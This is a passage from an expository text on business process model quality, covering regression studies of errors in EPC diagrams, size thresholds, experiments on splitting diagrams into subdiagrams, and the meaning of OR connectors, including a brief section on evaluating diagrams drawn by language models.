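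The researchers also report that the seven metrics explain 90% of the variation, as measured by Nagelkerke's R². This figure is probably too high because their prediction formula has no constant term. For such formulas, statistical software usually measures the improvement over a coin toss instead of over the actual error rate.

A formula usually fits the data it was built on better than new data, so Mendling and colleagues also tested theirs on 113 EPCs from four German textbooks. It classified 102 correctly (90.3%), identifying 16 of the 25 faulty diagrams with only two false alarms. Always guessing "no error" would have scored 77.9%, which is a better benchmark than the 50% for random guessing that Mendling uses. Even the lower end of the reported 95% confidence interval, 81%, is above 77.9%.

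Of the two weaker formulas, the one with size, density and sequentiality classified only 81.3% of the textbook diagrams correctly. The other, which used connector degrees, nesting depth and the number of parallel paths, classified 78.6% correctly, about the same as always guessing "no error". The choice of metrics therefore matters a good deal, and correlation with errors is not enough to make a metric a good predictor.

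The results may also not extend far beyond these collections. SAP diagrams account for 126 of the 215 faulty ones, so the coefficients partly reflect the habits of whoever drew the SAP diagrams. The test on textbook diagrams helps, but those were also EPCs from the same German-speaking tradition, and 65 came from a single book.

Predicting whether a finished diagram contains errors now has little practical use, because checking software gives a definite answer and can show where the fault is. Checking could be slow in 2008, when Mendling's software took 113 minutes on one textbook diagram with 288 elements. A check now usually takes milliseconds, so a modeler has no reason to settle for a probability. The regression is more useful as evidence about which ways of drawing diagrams tend to produce errors, which is how the seven guidelines use it.

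### The same SAP diagrams under a looser criterion

The number of errors found in a collection of diagrams depends on what counts as an error. Mendling, Verbeek and colleagues (2007) checked the same 604 SAP diagrams in *Detection and Prediction of Errors in EPCs of the SAP Reference Model* and found 34 faulty ones (5.6%), whereas the stricter check found 126.

They used relaxed soundness, which requires only that every part of the diagram take part in at least one run that ends properly. Suppose the claims diagram had an OR-split in place of XOR3 and an AND-join in place of XOR4. If both branches run, the process finishes, so the diagram meets this criterion. If only one runs, the process gets stuck, which the stricter criterion counts as an error. Relaxed soundness makes sense for diagrams that record how staff normally work, since people can sort out unforeseen situations themselves. Software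 that executes the diagram can't, so a reviewer who approves a diagram for automatic execution should insist on the stricter criterion.

After finding the 34 errors, the researchers tried to predict them, mostly from simple counts of arcs, events, tasks and connectors. The table compares the results with those of the seven-metric formula.

| Sample and formula | Diagrams | Faulty | Caught | False alarms | Correct | Always guessing "no error" |
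|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial EPCs, seven metrics | 1,974 | 213 | 155 | 37 | 95.2% | 89.2% |
| Textbook EPCs, same formula | 113 | 25 | 16 | 2 | 90.3% | 77.9% |
| SAP, looser criterion, 15 variables | 604 | 34 | 8 | 3 | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| SAP, looser criterion, 5 variables | 604 | 34 | 5 | 1 | 95.0% | 94.4% |

Two of the formulas have the same accuracy, 95.2%, but one catches nearly three quarters of the faulty diagrams and the other less than a quarter. Overall accuracy is not very informative when errors are rare, so an evaluation of a predictor should include how many faulty diagrams it catches.

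A version of the formula with eight variables missed some errors, including one in a diagram called "Certificate Creation". An AND-split in that diagram starts two paths that later meet at an XOR-join, so the process continues twice. The formula gave a 14% probability of an error. Repairing the diagram requires knowledge of the business, because either the split or the join could be the mistake, and checking software cannot determine which one the company intended.

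In the SAP study, control-flow complexity had no detectable effect on the odds of an error. The researchers attribute this to the metric's exponential weighting of OR-splits. Turning an AND-split with five branches into an OR-split raises the metric from 1 to 31, and they doubt that a modeler finds the diagram close to 31 times as complex. In the larger study, the metric was correlated with errors but again failed the significance test for inclusion in the regression.

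The counts of individual connectors were more informative. In the eight-variable version, each additional OR-join roughly doubled the odds of an error, while each additional OR-split roughly halved them. Adding one of each therefore left the odds almost unchanged, which suggests that unmatched connectors are the main problem. Additional start events lowered the odds, contrary to what one would expect from guideline 3. Mendling and colleagues explain that many SAP diagrams have several alternative triggers that join immediately, a simple pattern that is hard to get wrong.

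In *Error Metrics for Business Process Models*, Mendling and Neumann had more success predicting the same 34 errors with a formula that used only three metrics: size and two ratios, separability and structuredness. Nagelkerke's R² rose from less than 0.35 to 0.853. This formula does include the number of elements, so whether size appears to matter depends on which other metrics are available and which errors are counted.

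### Errors in BPMN diagrams

All of these results are for EPCs. *An Empirical Study of Error Patterns in Industrial Business Process Models* (Roy, Sajeev and colleagues, 2014) is a similar study of BPMN diagrams from industrial projects in banking, insurance, healthcare, retail and other fields. It looked for both logical faults and violations of the notation's rules. The most common violations were tasks with several arcs entering or leaving them and elements that were not properly connected. Such violations were frequent in retail and logistics and much rarer in insurance and healthcare.

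Their regression needed only two metrics, the number of elements and arcs per element, and classified 97.6% of the cases correctly. This doesn't show that it is better than the seven-metric formula, because the baseline accuracy depends on how common errors are in the sample. But the study supports the view that size and connectedness also matter in BPMN. Arcs per element appears in both formulas, which makes it one of the few metrics that researchers have found useful in two notations.

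The study counts both kinds of problem as errors, but they may have different causes, so a metric could predict one kind but not the other. A hanging element may be an oversight that a drawing tool could prevent, whereas a deadlock may mean the modeler lost track of how the branches interact.

### Diagrams drawn by language models

Language models can now draw a process diagram from a written description, and researchers have begun to evaluate these diagrams with the same kinds of metrics. *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models* (Lauer, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 open-source models on 105 texts, each paired with a BPMN diagram. It scores the output with 39 metrics for syntactic, semantic and pragmatic quality and for validity, and compares the models with human experts on a smaller set of texts.

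The language models did well on syntactic and pragmatic quality, and the humans did better on semantic quality, though the differences were fairly small. Larger models were not necessarily better. Producing a valid BPMN file was a major problem. The scores are probably out of date, because the tested models came out between April 2024 and April 2025 and those available at the end of 2026 are much more capable.

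Pragmatic quality is supposed to mean how well people understand a diagram, but Lauer and colleagues designed their metrics for automatic evaluation on a large scale. The good marks for pragmatic quality therefore show that the diagrams have the features researchers associate with easy reading, but not that anyone read them and answered questions about them correctly.

The 2007 formula may not work for machine-drawn diagrams. Its coefficients describe the mistakes of human modelers, who may lose track of a branch when a diagram gets large. A language model may fail for other reasons, and the relation between size and errors could be weaker, stronger or differently shaped. Lauer and colleagues criticize an earlier quality framework for using metrics to estimate how likely an error was without checking whether the diagram contained one. This criticism is stronger for machine-drawn diagrams,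 because the old probabilities have no empirical basis for them, while a checker finds deadlocks in the same way whoever drew the diagram.

Semantic quality is harder to measure automatically. Lauer and colleagues could measure it because they had a reference diagram for each text, but a company that asks a language model for a new diagram has no reference to compare it with. Someone who knows the business still has to check that the diagram describes the right process.

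## Choosing a size limit and splitting large diagrams

The number of elements is the easiest metric for a modeler to act on. Anyone can count elements without software, and under guideline 7, a diagram with more than 50 should be split up. But readers then have to fit the parts together again, so the rule is worth following only if readers misunderstand large diagrams and misunderstand smaller pieces less.

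### Where the number 50 comes from

The limit comes from the 2007 study of errors in 2,003 EPCs. For each possible minimum size, Mendling and colleagues calculated what share of the diagrams at least that large contained a formal error. The share rose with the minimum and was above 50% once the minimum reached 48 elements.

The figure covers all diagrams in the sample with at least 48 elements, and error rates rise with size, so it doesn't mean that a diagram with 50 elements has an even chance of containing an error. As an invented example, suppose 100 diagrams have at least 48 elements. Of the 60 with fewer than 70 elements, 24 contain errors, and of the other 40, 28 do. The error rate is then 52% for the whole group but only 40% for diagrams with 48 to 69 elements.

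The 50% mark is also just a convention. In the whole sample, 10.7% of the diagrams were faulty, so a company that wanted its large diagrams to be at most twice as risky as that would need a much lower limit. The study also suggests setting the threshold at the average size of the correct diagrams plus two standard deviations, which gives 45 elements (18.0 + 2 × 13.5). If sizes followed a normal distribution, only 2.5% of correct diagrams would be larger. But a normal distribution with that average and standard deviation would also give about 9% of the correct diagrams a negative number of elements, so the closeness of 45 and 48 is weak support for either threshold.

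Mendling and colleagues also calculated the 50% mark for other metrics and offered the results as candidate thresholds. The token splits metric in the table below is the number of parallel paths that AND- and OR-splits can start.

| Metric | More than half of the diagrams are faulty when the value is |
|---|---|
| Elements | over 48 |
| Arcs | over 62 |
| Connectors | over 8 |
| Events | over 22 |
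| Tasks | over 40 |
| Token splits | over 7 |
| Connector mismatch | over 9 |
| Structuredness | below 0.8 |

The threshold of 40 tasks is strangely high. A typical diagram with 48 elements has far fewer tasks than that, so a diagram with 40 is unusually large for this sample. The number of tasks was also the count most weakly correlated with errors (0.19, compared with 0.38 for all elements and 0.43 for connectors), so a limit on tasks alone, such as Bruce Silver's five to ten per level, relies on the least informative count. Much of the risk in a large diagram seems to come from its connectors.

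A modeler also can't learn from these data how much splitting helps, because they compare different processes rather than the same process drawn whole and in parts. For a rough estimate, suppose a diagram of 60 elements is split into three parts, each close to the sample's average size of 21 elements, and each part has the sample's overall 10.7% chance of an error. The chance that at least one part is faulty is then 1 − 0.893³, or 29%. That is lower than the 50% or more for the largest diagrams, but higher than the 10.7% for a single part. The estimate ignores mistakes in how the parts connect.

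### How many tasks are in 50 elements

Most people think of the size of a process in tasks, so the limit is easier to use when converted to tasks. The next table uses the average composition of the EPCs in the sample. The last two rows scale each column to 50 elements.

| | All diagrams | Correct | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements | 20.7 | 18.0 | 43.0 |
| Tasks | 6.0 | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| Events | 10.5 | 9.1 | 22.2 |
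| Connectors | 4.3 | 3.3 | 12.3 |
| Tasks per 50 elements | 14 | 16 | 10 |
| Tasks and connectors per 50 elements | 25 | 25 | 24 |

A diagram of 50 elements thus has about 14 tasks, or about 10 if its composition is like that of faulty diagrams, which have many more connectors per task. These estimates are based on averages, and individual diagrams can differ a lot. For example, a plain chain of 50 alternating events and tasks has about 25 tasks.

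The conversion works only for EPCs, where half of the elements are events, because BPMN needs few events. If a BPMN version keeps the 25 tasks and connectors and adds one start and one end, an EPC of 50 elements shrinks to about 27. Diagrams with several starts and ends would keep more events. The complaint procedure, for example, lost 10 of its 37 elements when its redundant events were removed, and at that rate 50 elements would become about 36. A BPMN diagram equivalent to an EPC at the limit therefore has about 27 to 36 elements. Applying the 50-element limit to BPMN without adjustment allows far more tasks than intended. In the claims diagram, half of the 16 elements are tasks, so a BPMN diagram of 50 elements with the same proportions would have 25 tasks.

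### Thresholds from ROC curves

Five years after the error study, Mendling and colleagues derived new thresholds from about 2,000 diagrams by adapting a standard technique, the ROC curve. For every possible size limit, the curve plots the share of faulty diagrams above the limit (the ones it catches) against the share of correct diagrams above it (the false alarms). A good threshold catches many faulty diagrams without flagging many correct ones. The area under the curve measures how well the metric separates the two groups across all limits. *A study of the effectiveness of two threshold definition techniques* (2012) lists ROC curves and the Bender method, which uses logistic regression, as the two most prominent ways to set such limits.

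The size threshold was 31.5, so a diagram passes if it has at most 31 elements. *Quality Assessment Strategy* (Corradini, Ferrari and colleagues, 2017), a technical report for a project that trained civil servants with process diagrams, reproduces this value and 17 others. The thresholds for structuredness (0.79) and token splits (7.5) hardly changed from the 2007 figures, while the threshold for connector mismatch halved from 9 to 4.5.

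The new size limit is much lower than 48 because the two methods measure different things. The older limit marks the size at which faulty diagrams become the majority. The new one comes from an ROC curve, which compares the percentage of faulty diagrams flagged with the percentage of correct ones flagged, regardless of how many diagrams each percentage represents. In the 2007 sample, correct diagrams outnumbered faulty ones by more than eight to one. To use invented percentages again, a limit that flagged 70% of the faulty diagrams and only 15% of the correct ones would look good on the curve, but it would flag about 150 faulty diagrams and 270 correct ones. Most diagrams with 35 elements may well be correct, so the lower limit is better used to choose diagrams for a second look than to reject them.

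Mendling and colleagues validated the thresholds on 429 EPCs from an Australian financial institution, then used the thresholds to add numbers to the seven guidelines. Guideline 1 is now to use no more than 31 elements, and guideline 7 is to split up a diagram with more than 31, so the two are now almost the same.

The 18 thresholds are not all independent. The density threshold is 0.033, and faulty diagrams fall below it. Density mostly measures how small a diagram is, and a typical diagram with 31 elements has a density of about 0.033, so this threshold repeats the one for size. Some of the others are too strict to use alone, and a diagram that satisfied all 18 could be little more than a chain. Cyclicity may not exceed 0.005, which rules out almost any loop, and depth may not exceed 0.5, which rules out putting any task between a split and a join. The correct claims diagram, redrawn as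 an EPC with 20 elements, exceeds five of the thresholds (cyclicity, depth, control-flow complexity, arcs per element and connector heterogeneity).

Corradini and colleagues adopt 31 as the limit for BPMN, but they count only activities and routing elements, not events. An EPC with 31 elements has only about 15 tasks and connectors, so their rule, taken literally, allows twice as many.

Experienced modelers had suggested a similar number earlier. Column 2's *Process model comprehension* (2009), a blogger's report on a conference tutorial by Jan Mendling and Hajo Reijers, presents the limit of 50. It adds that both the blogger and Reijers thought the limit should be lower, such as 20 to 30, even though Reijers had co-written the seven guidelines that include it. The blogger acknowledges that the research showed a definite advantage at 50, and says nobody knew whether a company would gain more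 from splitting its diagrams or from training the people who read them.

### What size does to readers

The limits of 50 and 31 are both based on errors people made while drawing diagrams. Reading a finished diagram is easier than drawing one because the modeler has already kept track of the branches, but harder because the reader doesn't know what the modeler had in mind. The study of readers that the guidelines cite can't show how size affects understanding, because all its diagrams had 25 tasks.

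Other experiments did vary size, with mixed results. Dikici, Turetken and Demirors (2018), in *Factors influencing the understandability of process models*, reviewed 45 empirical studies from 1995 to 2015. In one of them, which does not state how many people took part, size and diameter had a significant effect on how many questions readers answered correctly. In another, 78 people read small and large diagrams in UML, a notation for designing software. They did worse on the large ones, and a bad layout did more harm when the diagram was large. But three experiments on UML state diagrams, which had between 19 and 182 participants, found no significant correlation between understanding and structural complexity, including size. (The review's text reports these three as null results, while its summary table marks them as significant. At least one of the two must be wrong.)

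Only one set of results gives a number of elements at which diagrams become harder to read. Sánchez-González and other researchers used a family of experiments with readers to derive thresholds for sorting diagrams by how efficiently people understand them. Corradini and colleagues reproduce these thresholds.

| Efficiency of readers | Elements | Connectors | Arcs per element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very efficient | 31 | 0 | 0.4 |
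| Rather efficient | 37 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Rather inefficient | 50 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Very inefficient | 65 | 17 | 1.7 |

By this table, a diagram at the limit in guideline 7 is rather inefficient to read. The best category ends at 31 elements, the same number that the ROC curves gave for errors, but this match doesn't by itself show that 31 is a natural limit for the human mind.

The last column gives reason to doubt the table. A connected diagram with 31 elements needs at least 30 arcs, or about 0.97 per element, so its ratio cannot be as low as 0.4 or 0.6. The researchers probably fitted a curve to the diagrams they tested and extended it to values that no real diagram has. The size thresholds may be more reliable, but they come from the same analysis.

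Experimenters usually calculate efficiency as the number of correct answers divided by the time taken, so it can fall even when accuracy doesn't. A reader who answers every question correctly but takes twice as long on a larger diagram is half as efficient. That delay matters to an employee who consults a diagram during a busy shift, but for someone deciding whether to approve the diagram, accuracy matters much more than speed.

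Larger diagrams are probably harder to understand, but the evidence is too thin to say by how much. For BPMN, a limit of about 30 elements is sensible. It is close to three other figures: the 50-element limit for EPCs after subtracting their extra events, the 20 to 30 elements that Reijers preferred, and the size category with the best results in the experiments with readers. None of these figures is strong evidence. A diagram with 30 elements and 14 connectors deserves attention sooner than a clear chain of 35 elements, which can be left as it is.

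### Choosing what to move to a subdiagram

Before splitting a large diagram, a modeler can look for elements to delete, such as the redundant events in the complaint procedure. If the diagram is still too large, modelers usually move part of it to a subdiagram and show that part as a single task in the main diagram.

The part should have one entry and one exit. A task in the main diagram has one arc in and one arc out, so a part with the same shape can replace it without changing the rest. The claims diagram is too small to need splitting, but it shows the method. As before, a connector listed more than once is the same connector each time.

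```
Main diagram
start -> record claim -> XOR1 -> check papers -> XOR2 -> decide claim -> close file -> end
XOR2 -> request missing papers -> XOR1

Subdiagram "decide claim"
start -> AND1 -> inspect parcel -> AND2 -> XOR3 -> pay -> XOR4 -> end
         AND1 -> check policy -> AND2

XOR3 -> refuse -> XOR4
```

The main diagram has shrunk from 16 elements to 9, and the subdiagram has 10. In general, moving a part with k elements into a subdiagram removes k − 1 elements from the main diagram but adds 3 to the total, namely the new task and the subdiagram's start and end. Moving a block of four elements makes little sense, because it adds as many elements to the total as it removes from the main diagram.

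A part with several exits is harder to move into a subdiagram. Suppose the modeler had moved "check papers" and XOR2 but left "request missing papers" in the main diagram. The subdiagram would then have two exits, one for complete papers and one for incomplete ones. The main diagram would need a new XOR-split right after the subdiagram to route the claim, so the reader would meet the same decision twice. Moving the whole loop, from XOR1 to XOR2 and including the request, avoids this repetition.

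The one-entry, one-exit shape also helps the reader. Everything in "decide claim" finishes before "close file" starts, so a reader who knows that "decide claim" includes the parcel inspection can tell that the inspection happens before the file is closed, without studying the subdiagram. Researchers call this benefit abstraction or information hiding.

But the subdiagram can hide what a reviewer most needs to see. The faulty version of the process, with XOR connectors in place of AND1 and AND2, would have the same main diagram. The main diagram also no longer shows that the company may refuse a claim. Someone who approves only the main diagram has approved the order of four or five steps, but not how the company decides on a claim.

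The part of a diagram that is moved to a subdiagram determines which questions a reader can answer from one page. In the split above, the policy check and the payment are both in the subdiagram, so a reviewer can check on a single page that one always precedes the other. If the modeler had moved only the block from AND1 to AND2, the two tasks would be on different pages. It is therefore a good idea to list the rules a reviewer must verify before deciding where to split the diagram, and to keep the tasks in each rule together.

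This advice goes beyond what researchers have established. They have proposed splitting diagrams by size, by the data that tasks share and by who carries out the work, among other criteria. *Criteria and Heuristics for Business Process Model Decomposition* reviews these proposals and raises the then-open question of how the choice between them affects understanding. In an experiment with EPCs, readers understood a diagram better when its subdiagrams met five formal conditions for a good split than when they violated them. But the experiment only compared ways of splitting a diagram and did not include an unsplit one.

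### Tests of whole and split diagrams

Several experiments have compared flat diagrams, which show a whole process on one page, with versions split into subdiagrams. The experiment most favorable to subdiagrams is by Reijers, Mendling and Dijkman. According to Dikici and colleagues, 28 consultants answered questions about two real processes drawn as Workflow nets, a notation with a strict mathematical definition. Splitting the diagram made no significant difference for one process, but the consultants understood the split version of the other better. The researchers note that the second diagram had more subdiagrams, and cautiously conclude that splitting seems to help. But the experiment covered only two processes, so any other difference between them could explain the result equally well.

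In *Investigating expressiveness and understandability of hierarchy in declarative business process models*, Zugal, Soffer and colleagues (2013) studied a different kind of diagram, the declarative diagram, which states rules such as "B may happen only after A" and allows any order that breaks none of them. Nine people read four processes in split and flat versions. They found the split versions less mentally demanding but did not answer more questions correctly. With only nine readers, the experiment could have missed even a fairly large difference in accuracy, but the result is still a reason not to judge a split by how easy it feels to read.

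A larger pair of experiments used BPMN diagrams of two processes from the quality management system of a company with over 115,000 employees. Sixty of its employees took part in 2015 and 140 graduate students in 2016. The researchers drew each process in three forms: with separate subdiagrams, completely flat, and flat with a frame around each part that would otherwise have been a subdiagram. Each participant saw both processes, but in different forms. Half read on paper and half on a screen. All participants answered nine questions about each process, of which three needed only the main diagram, three needed only one subdiagram, and three needed both.

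Overall, the form made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.09) or efficiency (p = 0.72). Of the three types of question, accuracy differed significantly only on those about the inside of one subdiagram, which readers of both flat versions answered more accurately than readers of the split version. If splitting helps readers, it should help most with these questions, because it puts everything irrelevant out of sight. Participants also rated the completely flat diagrams easier to understand than the split ones.

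The researchers suggest that readers lost time and attention finding the right subdiagram and missed the context around it. For example, a person who sees only the "decide claim" page of the claims diagram doesn't know that the papers are already complete when the claim arrives there, and may imagine a problem that the main diagram rules out.

This is the best direct evidence on subdiagrams in BPMN, and it fits Avila's judgment that the evidence against subdiagrams is stronger than the evidence for them. However, both processes came from one company and involved several departments exchanging messages, which makes context unusually important. The analysis also treated the 400 results as independent, although each of the 200 participants contributed two, one per process, so the p-values may be too low.

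However, 15 process modeling experts in a study summarized by Dikici and colleagues preferred subdiagrams on separate pages to subdiagrams that open up inside the main diagram, because separate pages keep the main diagram simple. Unlike the readers in the BPMN experiments, experts who have drawn many diagrams know what is in the subdiagrams without looking.

Putting subdiagrams inside subdiagrams is probably worse than using a single level of them. Research on UML state diagrams found that splitting them had no effect or varying effects, and one study found that understanding declined as the levels of nesting increased. A modeler who has to split a diagram should use only one level below the main diagram if possible.

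### The cost of switching pages

Schreiber, Abbad-Andaloussi and Weber (2024), in *On the cognitive and behavioral effects of abstraction and fragmentation*, used eye tracking to study what happens when the answer to a question is spread over several pages. They showed 46 people a logistics process with 41 tasks, split into six fragments of six to eight tasks each. Each fragment was in a separate file, and participants could open only one file at a time. Participants judged eight statements about pairs of tasks. The two tasks were in the same fragment for four of the statements and in different fragments for the other four.

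The researchers used the eye-tracking data to divide the time each person spent on a statement into two phases. The search phase lasted until the person had looked at both tasks. In the inference phase, the person worked out how the tasks were related.

| Average | Both tasks in one fragment | Tasks in two fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 97.8% | 73.9% |
| Time per statement | 54 seconds | 118 seconds |
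| Search phase | 28 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Inference phase | 25 seconds | 78 seconds |
| Perceived difficulty (0 to 4) | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The share of wrong answers rose from about 2% to 26%. Participants also took longer, mostly after they had found both tasks. The search phase, when they looked through files for the second task, grew by only 17 seconds, while the inference phase that followed grew by 53. Their gaze moved less predictably in the inference phase, probably because they had to go back and forth between fragments to see how one led to the other. Better links and a search box would therefore remove only the smaller part of the extra time.

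The experiment had no flat version of the diagram, so it does not show that the same people would have done better with one. Tasks in different fragments are also farther apart in the process, and Figl and Laue found that distance lowers accuracy even on a single page, so some of the 24-point drop must come from distance alone. The fragments were also harder to connect than ordinary subdiagrams, because no main diagram showed their order. One fragment could start when another had changed the state of some object. For example, once the forklift had picked up a container, the container's state became "lifted", which was one of two conditions for the scanning fragment to begin. Readers had to work out the order from such conditions, and 18 of the 46 participants had no experience with process management.

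Schreiber and colleagues argue that their results apply to other ways of splitting. The effect probably has the same direction, since any split forces a reader to remember one page while looking at another. It should be smaller for a main diagram with a few subdiagrams, because the top page shows how the parts fit together. In the BPMN experiments, readers of split and flat versions did not differ significantly in accuracy on questions that needed both levels.

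### Keeping a large diagram on one page

A flat diagram with frames around its parts is often a better choice than a set of subdiagrams. In BPMN, such a frame is called a group, and it doesn't affect how the process runs. In the experiments with 200 readers, people were as accurate with groups as with a flat diagram without them, and both sets of readers did better on questions about one part than readers of separate subdiagrams. A group also gives a part a name while leaving its connectors visible, so a reviewer would still see that AND1 had become an XOR.

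This works only if people can read the page. The experimenters had to print the flat diagrams on A3 paper because the text was too small on A4. Participants who read on paper answered more accurately than those who used a screen, where they had to zoom and scroll through the flat diagrams. For a review meeting, a large printout may be more useful than splitting the diagram further.

Some processes are too big for a single sheet, and a company can have reasons other than readability for using subdiagrams. Several diagrams can share a subdiagram, and different departments can maintain their own. In those cases it may be best to keep the subdiagrams in the company's collection and prepare a flat version for whoever has to approve the process. If a flat version isn't practical, the reviewer should get every subdiagram along with the main diagram, and extra time to check the rules that involve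 tasks on different pages.

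## Choosing connectors and limiting the arcs at each one

Two diagrams of 30 elements can use very different connectors. Guideline 2 is to limit the number of arcs at each connector, and guideline 5 is to avoid OR connectors. To test whether these choices affect how well readers understand a diagram, researchers have to compare diagrams of about the same size, because a difference in size could also explain the result.

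### Twelve diagrams with 25 tasks each

Jan Mendling, Hajo Reijers and Jorge Cardoso ran such a comparison for *What Makes Process Models Understandable?* (2007), and Reijers and Mendling published a longer analysis in 2011. The readers were 73 students from process modeling courses in Eindhoven, Madeira and Vienna. Each of the twelve diagrams had 25 tasks, and a reader could earn up to nine points per diagram. The researchers obtained 847 of the 876 possible evaluations.

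The tasks had letters instead of names, so nobody could answer from knowledge of the business. Figl and Laue, who used ordinary labels, later listed such guessing as a limitation of their experiment and recommended meaningless labels for future ones. But letters also remove the help that readers get from task names in a real diagram.

Eleven of the twelve diagrams did not differ significantly in their scores. The exception was model L, which readers understood worse.

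Model L had an exclusive choice inside a loop. In a simplified version, task P leads to an XOR-split, with task Q on one branch and task R on the other. The branches meet at an XOR-join, after which the process either moves on or goes back to P. The question that caused the trouble is whether Q and R can both run for the same case.

Q and R can both run, because Q can run on the first pass and R on the second, after the process returns to P. Most readers of model L missed this. The experiment also included variants of model L that differed only in having an AND or an OR in place of that one XOR-split. In the cut-down version, an AND pair would make Q and R both run on every pass, and an OR pair would allow both to run on the same pass. Q and R can therefore both run in all three versions, but the reader needs to notice the loop only in the XOR version.

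Naming the activities would probably make the question easier. Suppose P is "look up the customer's details", Q is "phone the customer" and R is "write to the customer", and the clerk starts again if there is no reply. Most people would see that the clerk may phone on Monday and write on Tuesday.

Model L is a reason for caution about scores as well as loops. The researchers could ask only a handful of the 1,225 possible questions about each diagram, and model L might have scored about as well as the related models if they had chosen different ones.

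### What twelve averages can support

Mendling, Reijers and Cardoso also correlated the diagrams' average scores with metrics. A negative coefficient means readers tended to score lower on diagrams with higher values of the metric. The intervals in the table are rough 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the coefficients and the number of diagrams.

| Metric | Correlation with score | Significant? | 95% interval |
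|---|---|---|---|
| Average connector degree | −0.674 | Yes | −0.90 to −0.16 |
| Density | −0.618 | Yes | −0.88 to −0.07 |
| Number of OR-joins | −0.330 | No | −0.76 to 0.30 |

The 847 evaluations make each diagram's average fairly precise, but the correlation has only twelve points, one per diagram. With so few, a coefficient has to be beyond about ±0.58 to be significant. The effect of connector degree could therefore be very strong or too small to matter. The researchers also tested other metrics, and each additional one made it more likely that some metric would reach significance by chance.

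The siblings are a further problem because changing a connector from AND to XOR doesn't change its arcs, so siblings have the same average degree and density. The correlations thus depend on fewer than twelve distinct values of each metric. If the process behind model L happened to have high-degree connectors, the model's low score would have strengthened the correlation for a reason unrelated to degree.

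Density and degree probably also reflect the same effect. Every diagram has 25 tasks, so density here depends less on size than usual and more on the number of arcs between elements, and extra arcs usually mean higher degrees.

Later experiments give guideline 2 only indirect support. In *Quality Assessment of Business Process Models based on Thresholds*, Sánchez-González, García and colleagues tested 13 metrics in three experiments on understanding BPMN diagrams and three on modifying them. The five metrics that best explained understanding included arcs per element but not average or maximum connector degree, which were also tested. However, by their formula for correct answers, raising arcs per element from 1.0 to 1.2 reduces the number of correct answers by less than 0.1. Size also had little effect on accuracy, but it had a much larger effect on time. By their formulas, a reader takes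 about 50% longer with 40 elements than with 20, but gives only 0.1 fewer correct answers.

Low-degree connectors are still a sensible default, since no study here found that readers did better with high-degree ones. But a modeler can't determine from this evidence whether four arcs are acceptable and five are too many.

### Loops and exclusive choices

Figl and Laue's readers did worst on exclusiveness and repetition, and they also tended to overlook a loop around an exclusive choice. Each relation had 16 questions, and scores varied far more between the questions on exclusiveness than between those on the other relations, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points compared with 6 for order. Leaving out the one question about the loop would raise the average for exclusiveness from 70% to about 73%. So exclusiveness seems to be easy to understand in some parts of a diagram and very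 hard in others.

Figl and Laue mention an earlier experiment in which 42 students read a diagram with 12 tasks. Its results also differed between the four relations, but the numbers are hard to compare because the questions were worded differently. In Figl and Laue's own data, the differences in perceived difficulty were significant (p = 0.010), while the differences in accuracy fell just short of significance.

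A follow-up experiment suggests that loops are the main difficulty. In the results summarized by Figl and Laue (2016) in *Kognitive Belastung als lokales Komplexitätsmaß in Geschäftsprozessmodellen*, 155 people answered questions about four diagrams and were more often wrong when they had to analyze a loop. Figl and Laue point out that modelers draw loops and choices with the same XOR symbol, so a metric that only counts XORs mixes the two. For example, the parcel-claims diagram has four XOR connectors, but XOR1 and XOR2 form a loop while XOR3 and XOR4 enclose a choice. Counting loops and choices separately might predict readers' mistakes better.

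In the 2011 experiment, questions did not consistently get harder as the distance between two tasks increased, measured by the blocks a reader must leave and enter. Readers answered 80% of the questions correctly at a distance of 1, 77% at 3, 65% at 5 and 80% at 7, though only two questions had a distance of 7. Figl and Laue suggest that tasks far apart were more likely to have a cut element between them, a single point that every path must pass. This lets a reader see at once that one task comes before the other. But questions with a cut element between the tasks were not significantly easier overall (80% correct, compared with 76%).

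A reviewer should look for loops before judging any choice, because two tasks on different branches of an XOR-split exclude each other only if the process can't return to that split.

### How an OR-join knows when to continue

A reader needs to look only at an AND-join or XOR-join and its arcs to tell whether it may continue. For an OR-join, the reader also has to know which branches are still active.

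Favre and Völzer (2012), in *The Difficulty of Replacing an Inclusive OR-Join*, state when an OR-join may continue in a diagram without loops. At least one incoming arc must hold a token, and no token anywhere in the diagram may be on an arc from which a path leads to an empty incoming arc. A token counts even if it might later take another branch at an XOR-split and never reach the join, so the join has to wait until the token has passed that split.

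The bank's loan diagram from the metrics section shows what this requires of a reader. The listing leaves out the events and the loop, which lies entirely before XOR4. As before, a connector that appears on several lines is a single connector.

```
XOR4 -> XOR5 -> set up contract -> AND2 -> sign contract
XOR4 -> AND1 -> XOR5
        AND1 -> analyze requirements -> OR1
AND2 -> OR1 -> offer further products
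```

Suppose the contract is ready and a token has arrived at OR1 from AND2. For an existing client, no token can reach OR1's other arc, so the bank may offer further products at once. For a new client, the analysis may still be running, and if so the bank has to wait for it. A reader can't tell which case applies by looking only at OR1, because it depends on the choice at XOR4, several elements back, and there is no OR-split to show where to look.

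In a loop, the same rule can make the process stop permanently. Suppose two OR-joins are on one loop and each has a token on one incoming arc. A path leads from each join to the empty incoming arc of the other, so each has to wait for the other. Researchers call this a vicious circle. In *A New Semantics for the Inclusive Converging Gateway in Safe Processes*, Völzer (2010) proposed a rule that covers loops. It agrees with the usual rule on sound diagrams without loops, and with the simpler rule for OR-joins in blocks.

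Software makers have not agreed on a rule for OR-joins in loops. Dumas, Grosskopf and colleagues warned that the many ambiguities in the BPMN standard of the time might lead tools to run the same diagram differently. Prinz, Ha and Choi, in *Transformation of Cyclic Process Models with Inclusive Gateways to Be Executable*, tested nine tools that execute or simulate BPMN diagrams. All but one could run an OR pair outside a loop, and five could run OR-joins in a loop built from blocks. None could run their examples with OR-joins in an unstructured loop, because the tools got stuck or failed to bring parallel branches together.

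### The case for OR inside a closed block

The evidence against OR connectors in general is weaker than guideline 5 implies. Mendling and colleagues list the number of OR-joins among the metrics that correlated negatively with understanding in the experiment with 73 students, but the correlation of −0.330 was not significant. The remaining reasons for the guideline are formal errors and the OR-join's ambiguous meaning, but the errors in the SAP diagrams seemed to come from unmatched OR-joins, and the ambiguity mainly affects loops.

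Neither reason is strong when an OR-split and an OR-join enclose a few optional tasks outside a loop. Researchers agree on what such a block means, nearly all tools can run it, and the reader finds the matching split close by. Replacing the block can add many elements to the diagram. The table gives the number needed when a company may carry out any selection from two, three or four tasks.

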